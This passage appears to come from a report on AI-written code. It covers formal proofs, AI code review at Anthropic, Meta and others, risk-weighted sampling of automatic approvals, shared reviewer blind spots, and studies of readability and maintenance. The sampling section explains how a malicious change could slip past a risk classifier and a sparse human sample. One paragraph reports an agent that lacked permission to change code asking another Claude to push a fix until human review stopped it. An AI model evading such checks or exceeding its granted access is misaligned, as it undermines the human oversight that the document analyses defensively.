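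Advocates also argue that nobody needs to understand old code to maintain it, because an AI system can rewrite the program and prove it correct again when a requirement changes. Proofs used to take too long for this to be practical. According to ImperialViolet, the team that verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the code. In ImperialViolet's trial, several AI models proved four detailed properties of a decompression routine in about 20 minutes each. That was a small program, and the engineer who ran the trial isn't sure the method will scale. The new proof also covers only what is in the specification, so if users depend on something it leaves out, the rewrite may change it without anyone noticing.

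The reply about critical properties is convincing for memory errors, cryptography and other areas where experts largely agree on what can go wrong. It also means that people learn very little from hearing that a whole program is "formally verified". Keles wants developers to name the properties they have proved and the parts they are trusting. When verification took a team of experts years, readers could usually assume that the team had chosen properties worth proving, and other researchers examined the choice. An AI system can now prove a trivial property with almost no effort, so somebody has to read the list of theorems and look for what is missing.

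## The view that AI reviewers can do most of the reading

Most software has no formal specification to prove it against, so someone or something still has to read and judge the code. Supporters of the third view would give most of that reading to AI systems and save people's time for changes that could do serious harm. The engineer Addy Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that the days when a person read every line are over. He recommends that people spot-check most changes and read closely only where a mistake would have serious consequences.

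The alternative to AI review is often no review. Osmani cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. As the developers' teams used AI more, the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31 percent.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has described its own version of this practice most fully. The figures below about its code are the company's own.

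### How Anthropic reviews its code

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic's research institute in June 2026, reports that as of May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the lines merged into the company's production code. Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines and not their value, but the number of lines is what matters for reviewers. The number of changes has grown even faster since then. In a post about its source control, Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September.

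Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes the company's review process in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Claude looks for security problems while it writes the code. When somebody opens a pull request, several AI reviewers read it, each with one narrow job and access to records of past incidents. A reviewer that reports a bug must also show that the bug is real. Clinton prefers several narrow reviewers to one general reviewer because each can concentrate on its own task, and the others may catch what a mistaken or hacked reviewer lets through.

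Anthropic also sorts its code by risk. Some code bases require a person to approve every change, while in others an AI reviewer can approve a change by itself. The company logs each automatic approval with the reasons for it, and people read a sample weighted towards the riskier changes. A new AI reviewer starts on probation, during which a person must approve its comments, and Clinton's team tests it by trying to slip malicious changes past it.

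The team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, goes further. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes a classifier that decides whether a change needs approval from nobody, one person or two, although some parts of the code always need a person. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. Since Claude writes about 90 percent of this code, even the author may not have read all of it. Besides reviewing changes, the team releases them gradually so that it can quickly undo a bad one before it reaches everybody.

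Anthropic gives its customers more cautious advice in *AI in the PR review loop*, which tells them to set up their repositories so that a code owner has to approve each change.

### What the figures show

The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* first gave these numbers in March 2026, when Anthropic launched the AI reviewer as a product, so the 54 percent apparently includes the AI reviewer's own comments. The numbers show that many changes used to go through with little discussion and that more now get examined, but they don't show how many faults the reviewers missed or whether anybody fixed the ones they found. Osmani adds that Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1 percent of the AI reviewer's findings as wrong, which is encouraging, although an engineer in a hurry might ignore a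 bad comment without marking it.

Anthropic also tested the reviewer on its own history and found that an automatic review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. The existing process had missed these bugs, so the result is a good reason to add an AI reviewer. It is a much weaker reason to remove the human one, because the test left out all the bugs that people had caught in time and so doesn't show how many of those Claude would have missed. The current reviewers can also look up past incidents, which could inflate the results of such a test unless it hides the incidents it covers.

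The Claude Code team reports a more relevant result. From June to September 2026, its merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it later had to revert, or undo, fell by more than 40 percent. This makes it unlikely that lighter human review caused a wave of obvious failures. The total number of reverts may still have grown, since twice as many pull requests with a 40 percent lower revert rate would mean a fifth more reverts. Reverts also reflect only the faults that somebody noticed. A function that works but is needlessly hard to change would not show up for months or years, and a well-hidden security hole might never be noticed.

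Anthropic offers a judgement of that slower kind of harm, not a measurement. It says good code has to work, and another engineer has to be able to understand it and build on it. Many of its staff believed that Claude's code was worse than human code by the second standard in late 2025 and roughly equal by June 2026, and the company expected it to be better within a year. There was no full consensus. People who read less and less of the code are not ideal judges of how readable it is. Even if each line is as clear as a human's, reading eight times as many lines takes about eight times as long.

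### What a sample can catch

Anthropic's process depends heavily on the sample of approvals that people read. Clinton gives no sampling rate, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose AI reviewers approve 20,000 changes a day on their own, and three of those changes have a serious fault. If people read a randomly chosen share *r* of the approvals, the chance that the sample includes at least one of *k* faulty changes is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*. The table is based on an assumed reading time of ten minutes per change.

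| Share read | Changes read per day | Hours of reading | Chance of including at least one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 33 | 3% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 167 | 14% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 333 | 27% |
| 20% | 4,000 | 667 | 49% |

Even with more than 80 people reading all day, the company would have about a 50 percent chance of missing all three. This is why Anthropic weights its sample by risk. Suppose a classifier rates 1,000 of the 20,000 changes as risky, and people still read 200 changes, with 150 drawn from the risky group and 50 from the rest. If all three faulty changes are in the risky group, the chance of including at least one rises from 3 percent to 39 percent. If all three are in the other group, it falls to 0.8 percent.

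So the sample is only as good as the risk rating. The web company Vercel published figures for its classifier in *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. The classifier must quote lines from a change before rating it, and Vercel tuned it to err on the side of caution. It rates 92 percent of security changes and 93 percent of changes affecting data integrity as high risk, compared with 0.2 percent of styling changes. This sorts honest work well, but the classifier rates a change as low risk if it finds no sign of risk in the code, and an attacker would try to write such a change. Clinton's list of threats includes an agent that an attacker has tricked into making a malicious change.

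Readers may also miss the fault when a faulty change is in their sample. If they spot half the faults they look at, the 39 percent in the best case drops to 21 percent. By the time they read a change, the AI reviewer has already approved it, so the code may be running.

Random sampling is better at catching repeated mistakes than isolated ones. If the AI reviewers miss the same kind of fault three times a day for a month, a 1 percent random sample has about a 60 percent chance of including at least one example. The team can then correct the reviewers and search for the other cases. The same sample would probably miss a back door that was planted only once.

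### Other companies

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) reports the largest set of results, from a system called RADAR. RADAR filters changes by who or what wrote them, gives each a risk score, has an AI model review it and runs final checks before merging. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes that look safe, so they should do better than the rest whoever reviews them. Meta later relaxed the risk limit from the 25th to the 50th percentile, which raised the approval rate to 60 percent. The incident rate among the changes allowed only under the looser limit would be a fairer test of the AI reviewer.

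According to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026), the machine-learning library PyTorch now uses an open-source relative of RADAR to approve pull requests from its own maintainers, and OpenAI describes similar automation that still has people review risky changes. Microsoft's team for the .NET programming platform has turned on AI review for every pull request. According to Pipeline Mag's *GitHub Copilot Can Approve Pull Requests, Then Close Its Own Comments* (2026), an AI-generated article, approval from the AI reviewer Copilot has been able to satisfy a project's required-approval rule on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, since September 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published figures as detailed as Anthropic's or Meta's, and in its public guide, Google still asks a human reviewer to look at every line.

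Results elsewhere are mixed. Clinton reports that the software company Intercom approves 19 percent of its pull requests automatically, and that its downtime from faulty changes fell by 35 percent while deployments doubled. At Honeycomb, which makes monitoring software, merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74 as AI came to write most new code. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes. So each change was about as safe as before, but the engineers had more incidents to explain.

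### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Several reviewers are much better than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss a fifth of all faults. If their misses are unrelated, fewer than one fault in a hundred gets past all three. If they all miss the same faults, the second and third reviewers add nothing.

Clinton says that Anthropic's narrow reviewers "do not share biases and blindspots". Giving them different jobs and separate information probably reduces the overlap, since a reviewer told to look only at database access won't get distracted by the page layout. But the blogger paddo (2026) points out in *Claude Reviewing Claude* that every AI reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude, and so is the code's main author. Paddo checked 51 cases in which a second AI model had reviewed a change that Claude had already passed, and in 29 of them the second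 model found a serious bug. These are one developer's logs, and paddo may have asked for a second opinion mainly on difficult changes. A fresh review by Claude might also have found some of the bugs. Even so, 29 out of 51 makes it hard to believe that the reviewers have no blind spots in common.

Supporters can reply that this is a reason to use several companies' models, which Osmani recommends for high-stakes code. He describes an engineer who ran four commercial AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. They flagged 617 places in the code, of which 93 percent were flagged by only one reviewer and none by all four. Osmani takes this as a strong argument for variety, and it is. But if four reviewers find mostly different problems, a fifth would probably find more, so approval by any one of them is weak evidence that a change is sound.

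### Whether AI reviewers favour AI-written work

An AI reviewer might also be too lenient with code that resembles what it would have written, because a familiar style could make a fault look normal. If so, the reviewer would be least reliable on the kind of code that is now most common at Anthropic.

The closest evidence in Anthropic's own material concerns research decisions, not code review. For *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, then prompted Claude models to propose a next step. A separate Claude judge, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's proposal better than the researcher's next step 64 percent of the time. To check for bias, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the judge rated the models' proposals better only about 20 percent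 of the time.

This rules out a judge that always sides with AI, but the judge could still have a smaller bias, because nobody knows how often the models' suggestions really were better. If they were better 10 percent of the time in the second test, the judge still favored them far too often. Even a modest bias would affect more than code review, because Anthropic also uses a Claude judge to decide whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. The 76 percent success rate Anthropic reports for the most open-ended tasks comes from those judgments.

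Researchers could test this directly by putting the same fault into two versions of a change, one in a human style and one in Claude's, and comparing how often the reviewer finds it. Clinton's team already plants malicious changes to test new reviewers, so it would only have to vary the style.

### Who can question the reviewer

Osmani, who favours AI review, worries about what he calls "borrowed confidence". One model writes the code, another reviews it and a third decides that the work is finished. The people in charge then trust the change because the models approved it, although none of these people has understood it.

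The Claude Code team has moved partly in this direction. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team says nobody keeps a complete picture of its code, and that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. In *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, Osmani (2026) adds that on that team, an agent often handles reviewers' comments, so the author may return to a pull request that has already changed. An employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* says that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

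No one person understands all of a large program written by people, but each part usually has an author with the understanding of it that Naur called a theory, whereas there may be nobody who has that understanding of any part of an AI-written program.

People can still stop some changes without understanding the code. Clinton describes an agent that investigates failures at Anthropic and has no permission to change the software. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude that could write code and asked it to push a fix. Human review stopped the request. A reviewer could refuse it just because the agent was not supposed to change anything. This is good evidence for keeping human approval steps, but this kind of check would not catch a subtly wrong fix that came through the proper route.

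The best reply to this objection is that human reviewers often didn't question much either. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) examined 77,949 merged pull requests and found that 62 percent of approvals contained no words. In 509 cases the approval came faster than anyone could have read the change. Reviewsaur has a commercial interest in this finding, since it sells a tool that quizzes people on the code they approve, and a silent reviewer may have read carefully and found nothing wrong. But AI review should be compared with human review as it was actually done, and by that standard an AI reviewer that reads every change and records its reasons is an improvement.

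The reasons that AI reviewers record are useful only if somebody can tell when they are bad. Wang and colleagues write that code review is meant to spread knowledge of the code through the team as well as to find faults. People who read a few hundred changes out of many thousands get much less of that knowledge, but they have to judge the AI reviewers' reasons. Anthropic could test whether they can still do this by planting known faults in the sample they read, as it already does to test new AI reviewers.

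## Whether AI-written code is harder to read, debug and maintain

By June 2026, many of Anthropic's staff thought that Claude's code was about as easy for another engineer to build on as human-written code. Several research groups have tried to test such opinions. Some scored the text of AI-written functions, some tracked AI-written files through months of changes, and two had people or coding agents work on code they had inherited. Their results conflict, partly because the groups measured different things.

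### How researchers score readability

Cyclomatic complexity, one of the most widely used measures, is the number of independent paths through a function. Tools calculate it by counting the points where the code branches, such as an `if` or a loop, and adding one. The long version of the room-booking function has one loop and one `if`, so its complexity is 3. The plain version has a complexity of 1, or 2 in tools that count `and` as a branch.

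This measure takes no account of what readers think. Buse and Weimer (2010), in *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, started from readers' opinions instead. They had 120 computer science students rate 100 short pieces of Java code from 1 to 5, and built a model to predict the ratings from features of the text. Posnett, Hindle and Devanbu (2011), in *A Simpler Model of Software Readability*, predicted the same ratings better with only three quantities:

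*z* = 8.87 − 0.033 *V* + 0.40 *Lines* − 1.5 *Entropy*

The estimated probability that a piece of code belongs to the more readable group, with an average rating above 3.14, is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

*V* is volume, *N* log₂ *n*, where *N* is the number of tokens (names, numbers, keywords and symbols) and *n* is the number of different tokens. *Entropy* measures how evenly the text uses its characters. It is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each character's share of the text. Higher volume and entropy lower the score, while more lines raise it because the same tokens are spread over more space.

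The table applies the formula to the two booking functions. Every bracket and comma counts as a token, and every space and line break counts as a character.

| | Plain version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 2 | 8 |
| Tokens (*N*) | 20 | 68 |
| Different tokens (*n*) | 13 | 31 |
| Volume (*V*) | 74.0 | 336.9 |
| Entropy | 3.90 | 4.03 |
| *z* | 1.37 | −5.09 |
| Estimated probability of "readable" | 80% | 0.6% |

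The formula gives a higher score to the version that most programmers would prefer, but its scores are easy to manipulate. Adding thirteen blank lines would raise the long version's score from 0.6 percent to about 53 percent. A comment explaining that endings sort before beginnings would help the next editor, but it adds about as much to the score as one blank line. Replacing `d` with a name like `open_bookings` leaves the volume unchanged, because the formula counts different names regardless of their meaning.

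Posnett and colleagues warned against applying the formula blindly to any code. The students had rated fragments of 4 to 11 lines, none of them a whole function, so even the two-line booking function is outside the range. When they tried the formula on whole classes from Lucene, a search library, only one of the classes longer than about 250 lines was rated readable. Posnett and colleagues had no human ratings to check this against.

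### Scores and understanding

Code can get a high readability score even if readers don't understand it. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019) give the example of four short lines, with clear names, that fetch a web cookie. They expect every published measure to rate the lines as readable, but a programmer who has never used that library can't tell whether fetching the cookie might fail, which somebody debugging the program would need to know.

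Researchers tested whether 121 measures of code, its documentation and the reader's experience track how well people understand the code. Fifty students and 13 professional developers studied methods from ten open-source Java projects, said whether they understood each one, and if so answered three questions about it. Across the 444 results, the strongest correlations were only about 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. One of these was the opposite of what would be expected, as readers did slightly worse on code whose wording was more coherent. *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability*, a smaller experiment, also failed to confirm an earlier link between measures of the code and how well people understood it.

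Combining many measures helps only a little. In *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction*, De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026) trained six kinds of machine-learning model on data from both the student ratings and Scalabrino's experiment. Of the models they trained, 47 percent did worse than a naive baseline.

De Silva and colleagues also tried adding the number of false alarms from four verifiers, tools that try to prove the absence of certain errors, but the alarms made no significant difference to the predictions. An earlier analysis had found a small correlation between these alarms and how hard people found the code. If the alarms had improved the predictions, a project already using verifiers could have used them, with little extra work, as a warning that its code was becoming hard to follow.

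Asking programmers whether they understand the code isn't a safe substitute either. De Silva and colleagues tabulate data from Scalabrino's experiment showing that in 20 percent of all cases, people said they understood a method but then got fewer than two of the three questions right. They also cite a study by Sergeyuk and colleagues, which found that existing readability models poorly matched people's judgements of AI-written Java. So studies that score AI-written code automatically are fairly good evidence of how its text differs from human code, but much weaker evidence of whether people will understand it.

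### Functions from people and from recent models

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, gave 2,735 Python tasks to five models: GPT-5, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3, DeepSeek-v4 and Qwen 3.5. A thousand of the tasks came from open-source projects and the rest from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. The researchers compared each answer with a human version written before 2022, using their own readability model, which matches human labels about three-quarters of the time.

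The AI version scored higher in 57 percent of comparisons on the open-source tasks and 51 percent on the exercises. The overall difference was statistically significant but small (effect size 0.104). The human code was probably harder to beat on the exercises, because Ye and colleagues chose the most popular solution to each one. They had no tests for the open-source functions, so some of the readable AI versions may not work.

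They then examined a thousand pairs by hand to see what made the worse version in each pair hard to read. Human code most often lacked explanation or had an inconsistent style. The most common fault in AI code was too much complexity for the task, followed by comments that repeated what the code already showed. The AI versions also called unfamiliar libraries without explaining them, kept several variables for the same purpose, and had blank lines that separated nothing. The formula from 2011 would give code a higher score for those blank lines. The researchers had picked the most readable of the five AI answers to each task, so typical AI code may have more of these faults.

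Unnecessary complexity is probably harder for a reviewer to recognise than a missing comment. A reviewer can see that a comment is missing and ask the author, but has to understand the code before concluding that a simpler version would do. In the booking example, the editor couldn't tell whether somebody had wanted the counting method for a reason.

Asking for readable code helps somewhat. Ye and colleagues gave Claude 4.6 328 small problems, each worded in 16 ways, and scored the answers that passed their tests. When the prompt was otherwise just a description of the task, adding a style request or a list of things to avoid improved the scores significantly. Telling the model to act as an expert made no clear difference. When one part was removed from the full prompt, only the loss of the function signature, the line that names the function and its inputs, had a significant effect. But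 prompt wording explained less than 30 percent of the variation in the scores, so a team can't rely on prompting alone.

### Shorter code that may do less

A much larger comparison found AI code to be simpler than human code. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, took 787,562 human functions in Python, Java and C and had three AI models write each one again from its description and signature. The AI versions had about half the lines and half the cyclomatic complexity. The researchers also trained simple language models to predict the next token in each author's code, and found that the three AI models' code was statistically closer to each other's than to human code.

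A predictable style could make code easier to skim, since the reader has seen the pattern before. It might also make an unusual line harder to notice. Improta and colleagues did not test either effect on readers.

The shorter versions may do less. Human-written functions in mature projects have often gained checks for odd inputs and failures over the years, and a short description rarely mentions them all. An AI model given only the description has no information about the rest. If the AI version leaves out the human function's check for bookings that end before they start, it will have fewer lines and paths, but it will accept invalid bookings.

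Most of the models were also old by 2026 standards. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote one of the Python and Java versions, and its newer gpt-oss-20B wrote one of the C versions. The other two models were DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. Improta and colleagues also tested a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks. Their automatic tools reported defects in about two-thirds of its answers and security problems in about a third. They chose these tasks because earlier code for them had many problems, so the result shows that the newer model still makes such mistakes but doesn't measure how often it makes them in ordinary work.

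### When agents try to improve readability

Coding agents also revise existing code to make it clearer. In *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?*, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.4 million commits (saved sets of changes) by agents for words such as "readability" and "clarity", and found them in only 0.3 percent. This probably undercounts these revisions, because an agent can tidy code without saying so.

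In a sample of 231 commits the agents made to Python code, 42 percent dealt with complicated or overlong logic, compared with 18 percent in an earlier study of human developers. The agents improved names less often than people did, at 14 percent compared with 20 percent.

The usual measures suggest that many of these changes made the code worse. Horikawa and colleagues compared the code before and after 403 commits. Cyclomatic complexity rose in 43 percent of them and fell in 10 percent. The Maintainability Index, a score that combines length, complexity and volume, fell in 56 percent. The code grew longer in 72 percent.

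The agents may still have made the code more readable. An agent that splits a long function into three well-named ones will usually add lines, and may raise the total complexity because each new function has at least one path of its own, but a reader might still find the result clearer. Some commits also mixed readability work with other changes, which could account for part of the growth. Since nobody had programmers read the code before and after, the study is better evidence that agents tend to add code, which takes extra time to read, than that they make code harder to understand.

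### What happens after the code is merged

Later maintenance is a more direct test than a readability score. Technical debt is the term for shortcuts in design or code that make later changes take more work. In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to have agents redo fixes that developers made before 2021 in long-running open-source projects, then compare how the debt grows from one release to the next. They expect it to grow faster in the agents' versions. Despite its title, the paper has no results yet. It is a registered report, a study plan published in advance. The study would also measure debt with automatic analysis tools, so even a clear result would not show how much longer the next change would take a person.

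*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares pull requests from five agents with human ones in real projects, looking at error-prone patterns, maintainability, later rewriting and reverts. On several of these measures, the agents differ more from one another than from people. An average for AI-written code may therefore be a poor guide to the agent a particular team uses.

Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, followed 508 AI-written files and 508 human-written files from the same 100 projects for at least six months. The agents were Copilot, Claude, Devin and Cursor, and all the files dated from before August 2025. In the first month, the AI-written files received about half as many changes as the human-written ones, but the gap narrowed later. Over the whole period, the AI-written files had about a third fewer bug fixes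 than the human-written ones (181 compared with 284).

If AI-written code were much more fragile than human code, we would expect it to get more fixes, so this is some evidence that it isn't. But Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may have avoided files they found hard to understand, or that some files may not have been in active use. The projects may also have given the agents easier tasks.

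New features were the most common reason for changing the AI-written files. Sawada and colleagues suggest that the first versions often didn't cover everything the project needed. The files may also have been useful enough for people to want more from them.

In 2025, people made 83 percent of the later changes to files written by AI agents. This figure is based on the name on each commit, so it includes changes that developers pasted in from an AI system's answer.

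Evidence from whole projects is less encouraging. Sawada and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues, who found that coding agents sped up development at first, but that code complexity later rose by 41 percent and warnings from analysis tools by 30 percent. A project's complexity can rise even if each AI-written function is simple. A project with 100 functions of complexity 6 has a total complexity of 600. If an agent writes 300 functions of complexity 3, each is easier to follow, but the total is 900 and the maintainer has three times as many functions to search.

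### Experiments on building on other people's code

Researchers can remove some of these uncertainties by giving people the same task with different starting code. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, did this with 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, new participants were randomly assigned these solutions and had to extend them without AI.

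Borg and colleagues found no significant difference in the second group's speed or code quality, whether or not the solutions they received had been written with AI. They concluded that any benefit from the earlier AI use was small and very uncertain. The assistant had cut the median time for the original feature by 31 percent, so in this experiment the first developers saved time without noticeably slowing the next ones or making their code worse.

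This experiment is the best evidence here about human maintainers because it measures what they did instead of scoring the code's text. But it dates from late 2024, when assistants mostly completed lines or answered questions and a developer still put the solution together, and so probably understood most of it. The experiment doesn't cover agents that work overnight and can leave code nobody has understood. The participants also added a feature to a single application, which is a different job from finding a fault in a large system.

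Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with full coding agents in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, but had agents do the follow-up work too. They removed the bodies of some functions from real projects and had an agent write new ones. They kept only the cases where the new code passed the existing tests and didn't already solve the follow-up task. An agent then tried that task twice, starting once from the human code and once from the agent's code.

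The four models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, and each worked on tasks from four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the model solved fewer tasks when it built on its own code. The largest drop was for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of relatively large changes to professional software, where its success rate fell from 45 to 32 percent. Some of the other gaps mean very little. On one benchmark, all the models could be compared on only 16 tasks, so GPT-5's drop of 12.5 percentage points there is a difference of two tasks.

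The length and complexity of the earlier code mostly didn't explain the failures. The clearest signs of trouble were small differences in how the agent's code checked its inputs and handled errors. The two booking functions show how this can happen. They pass the same four tests but disagree about a booking that runs from 9 to 9. A later feature that relies on the plain version's answer will fail if somebody builds it on the long version, however readable that version is.

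The human code may have had an unfair advantage. The developers who wrote the follow-up tasks and their tests were working with the human version, so the tests may require its particular behaviour. The models may also have seen the human code during training, since most of it is public. Patel and colleagues may therefore have partly measured how closely the agents' code matched the original. A mismatch is still a problem for a project, because other parts of a program come to depend on details that no test checks.

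These results also weaken the argument that people can leave code unread because an AI system can maintain whatever another AI system wrote. Agents were somewhat worse at maintaining AI-written code than human-written code. Later models may have closed the gap, but better scores on isolated tasks wouldn't show that they had.

### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies tested models of different ages. Improta and colleagues mostly tested older models and found that their code was simpler than human code, while Ye and colleagues tested newer ones and found that unnecessary complexity was the most common fault in the code. Neither result is a safe guide to later models, and GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 all had successors by December 2026.

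How much code a study examines at once matters even more. A researcher who looks at one function at a time can find bad names and tangled loops, but can't see that four functions in different files do nearly the same thing or that changing one will break another. Ye and colleagues looked for functions that depended too heavily on other parts of a program and found none, which they attributed to studying each function alone. Studies of single functions are mostly reassuring, while the clearest warnings come from work on whole projects, such as the rise in complexity that He and colleagues found and the drops in Patel's experiment.

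People and agents may also have trouble with different things. The developers in Borg's study coped equally well with both kinds of code, while the agents in Patel's did not. The developers may have noticed odd assumptions and worked around them. It is equally possible that code a developer wrote with an assistant in 2024 was better than code an agent wrote alone. Separating these explanations would require testing how well people extend code that agents wrote on their own. Patel and colleagues considered including this test but left it out because they would have needed to recruit many developers.

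### What is known about debugging

No published study appears to have timed people looking for the same fault in AI-written and human-written code, so the evidence on debugging is indirect. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) describes research in which Copilot's code was less complex than human code, and suggests that faults in it therefore take less effort to find and fix. That inference is weak, because complexity was a poor predictor of understanding in Scalabrino's experiment.

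Sawada and colleagues counted how often somebody fixed a bug in a file, not how long each fix took. A file with one fix that took a team a week would look better than a file with three ten-minute fixes. On the 210 bug-fixing tasks in Patel's experiment, agents did about 4 percentage points worse on average when they started from agent-written code, the smallest drop for any kind of task. But each task came with a written description of the problem, while somebody debugging a live system often has only a user's complaint.

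The evidence suggests that a typical AI-written function from a recent model is probably not much harder to read than a human one, and that a person fixing a fault inside it is unlikely to be at a great disadvantage. It doesn't show that AI-written systems are as easy to debug as human ones. Much of the work of debugging a large system is finding which part is responsible, and readable functions help only once the programmer knows where to look. In Naur's factory example, the original team easily solved problems that the customers' programmers could not.

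The evidence is thinnest for large systems that agents wrote mostly by themselves, where there may be no original team to ask. Researchers could adapt Borg's two-phase design by having agents and human teams build the same medium-sized program, planting matching faults in both versions, and timing newcomers as they look for the faults. The newcomers should be able to use AI tools, as they would at work. But then the researchers would also have to ask them what caused each fault, because an agent could repair the program without its user learning why it had failed.

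## Whether reviewers understand code they did not write

Reviewers struggled with each other's code long before AI systems wrote any of it. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird described how people at Microsoft reviewed their colleagues' code. They watched 17 employees do real reviews, sorted 570 review comments by type, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

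In Bacchelli and Bird's study of code review, programmers most often named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. Yet only 14 percent of review comments were about defects, and most of those dealt with simple mistakes, such as a forgotten case. Twice as many comments suggested tidier code. Bacchelli and Bird attribute this to reviewers' lack of understanding of the changes. Programmers said that finding defects required a better understanding of the change than any other goal of review, and many interviewees called understanding their main difficulty without being asked about it. A reviewer who can't work out what a change is for can still comment on its formatting, and one senior developer had seen reviewers do that while missing security problems.

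Knowing the files helps reviewers a lot. In the survey, 91 percent of programmers said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82 percent said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed. Reviewers who got stuck often talked to the author in person. An agent can also answer questions about its code, but unless it has kept a record of its work, its answer may be a guess made after the fact.

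Reviewers probably also miss more defects as changes grow. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research, also on human-written code, which found that the size of a change and how it is spread across files affect how well reviewers detect defects. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. The developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. It made no clear difference whether the revision was labelled as written by a person or an AI system.

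### Whether the AI label changes the verdict

A reviewer might understand AI-written code but mark it down out of prejudice. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, tested this with 447 software engineers at Microsoft. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied whether the author appeared junior or very senior, and whether the description said the author had used AI.

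The AI label had no detectable effect on how the Microsoft engineers rated the code or its author. An earlier experiment by Gai and colleagues at a Chinese technology company found a penalty for using AI, but almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves. Nearly all the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code. They did, however, rate the same code as less readable and less secure when they thought a junior colleague had written it, so readability ratings may partly reflect reviewers' opinions of the author.

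Butler and colleagues collected ratings, which don't show whether anyone understood the code. Finding that out requires asking people questions about it. Some participants left no comments, even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers began requiring at least one comment partway through the study. They also didn't check whether every engineer had noticed the AI label.

### An experiment with students and a coding agent

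Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students such questions in *(Im)Paired Programming*. Each student had up to 50 minutes to build a web version of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board, in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half the students, chosen at random, worked with a coding agent that edited their files, let them accept or reject each edit, and summarised what it had done. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general help and snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

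The students then answered 12 questions about their own code. They could no longer see the code, except for any snippet included in a question. The researchers used an AI model to tailor the questions to each student's program. Nobody had told the students to expect questions.

Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the game's requirements, but they understood their code less well. They got about two-thirds of the questions right, compared with about 85 percent for students with the chatbot. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Here it was above 0.80, which researchers conventionally call large. It varied a lot between types of question:

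| What the question asked | Agent users | Chatbot users | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The largest gap is the least worrying for code review. People who typed a line are likely to recognise it later, but a reviewer has the code on screen and doesn't need to remember it. The question about a snippet's purpose is closer to a reviewer's job, and the agent users still did much worse on it, even though they could see the snippet.

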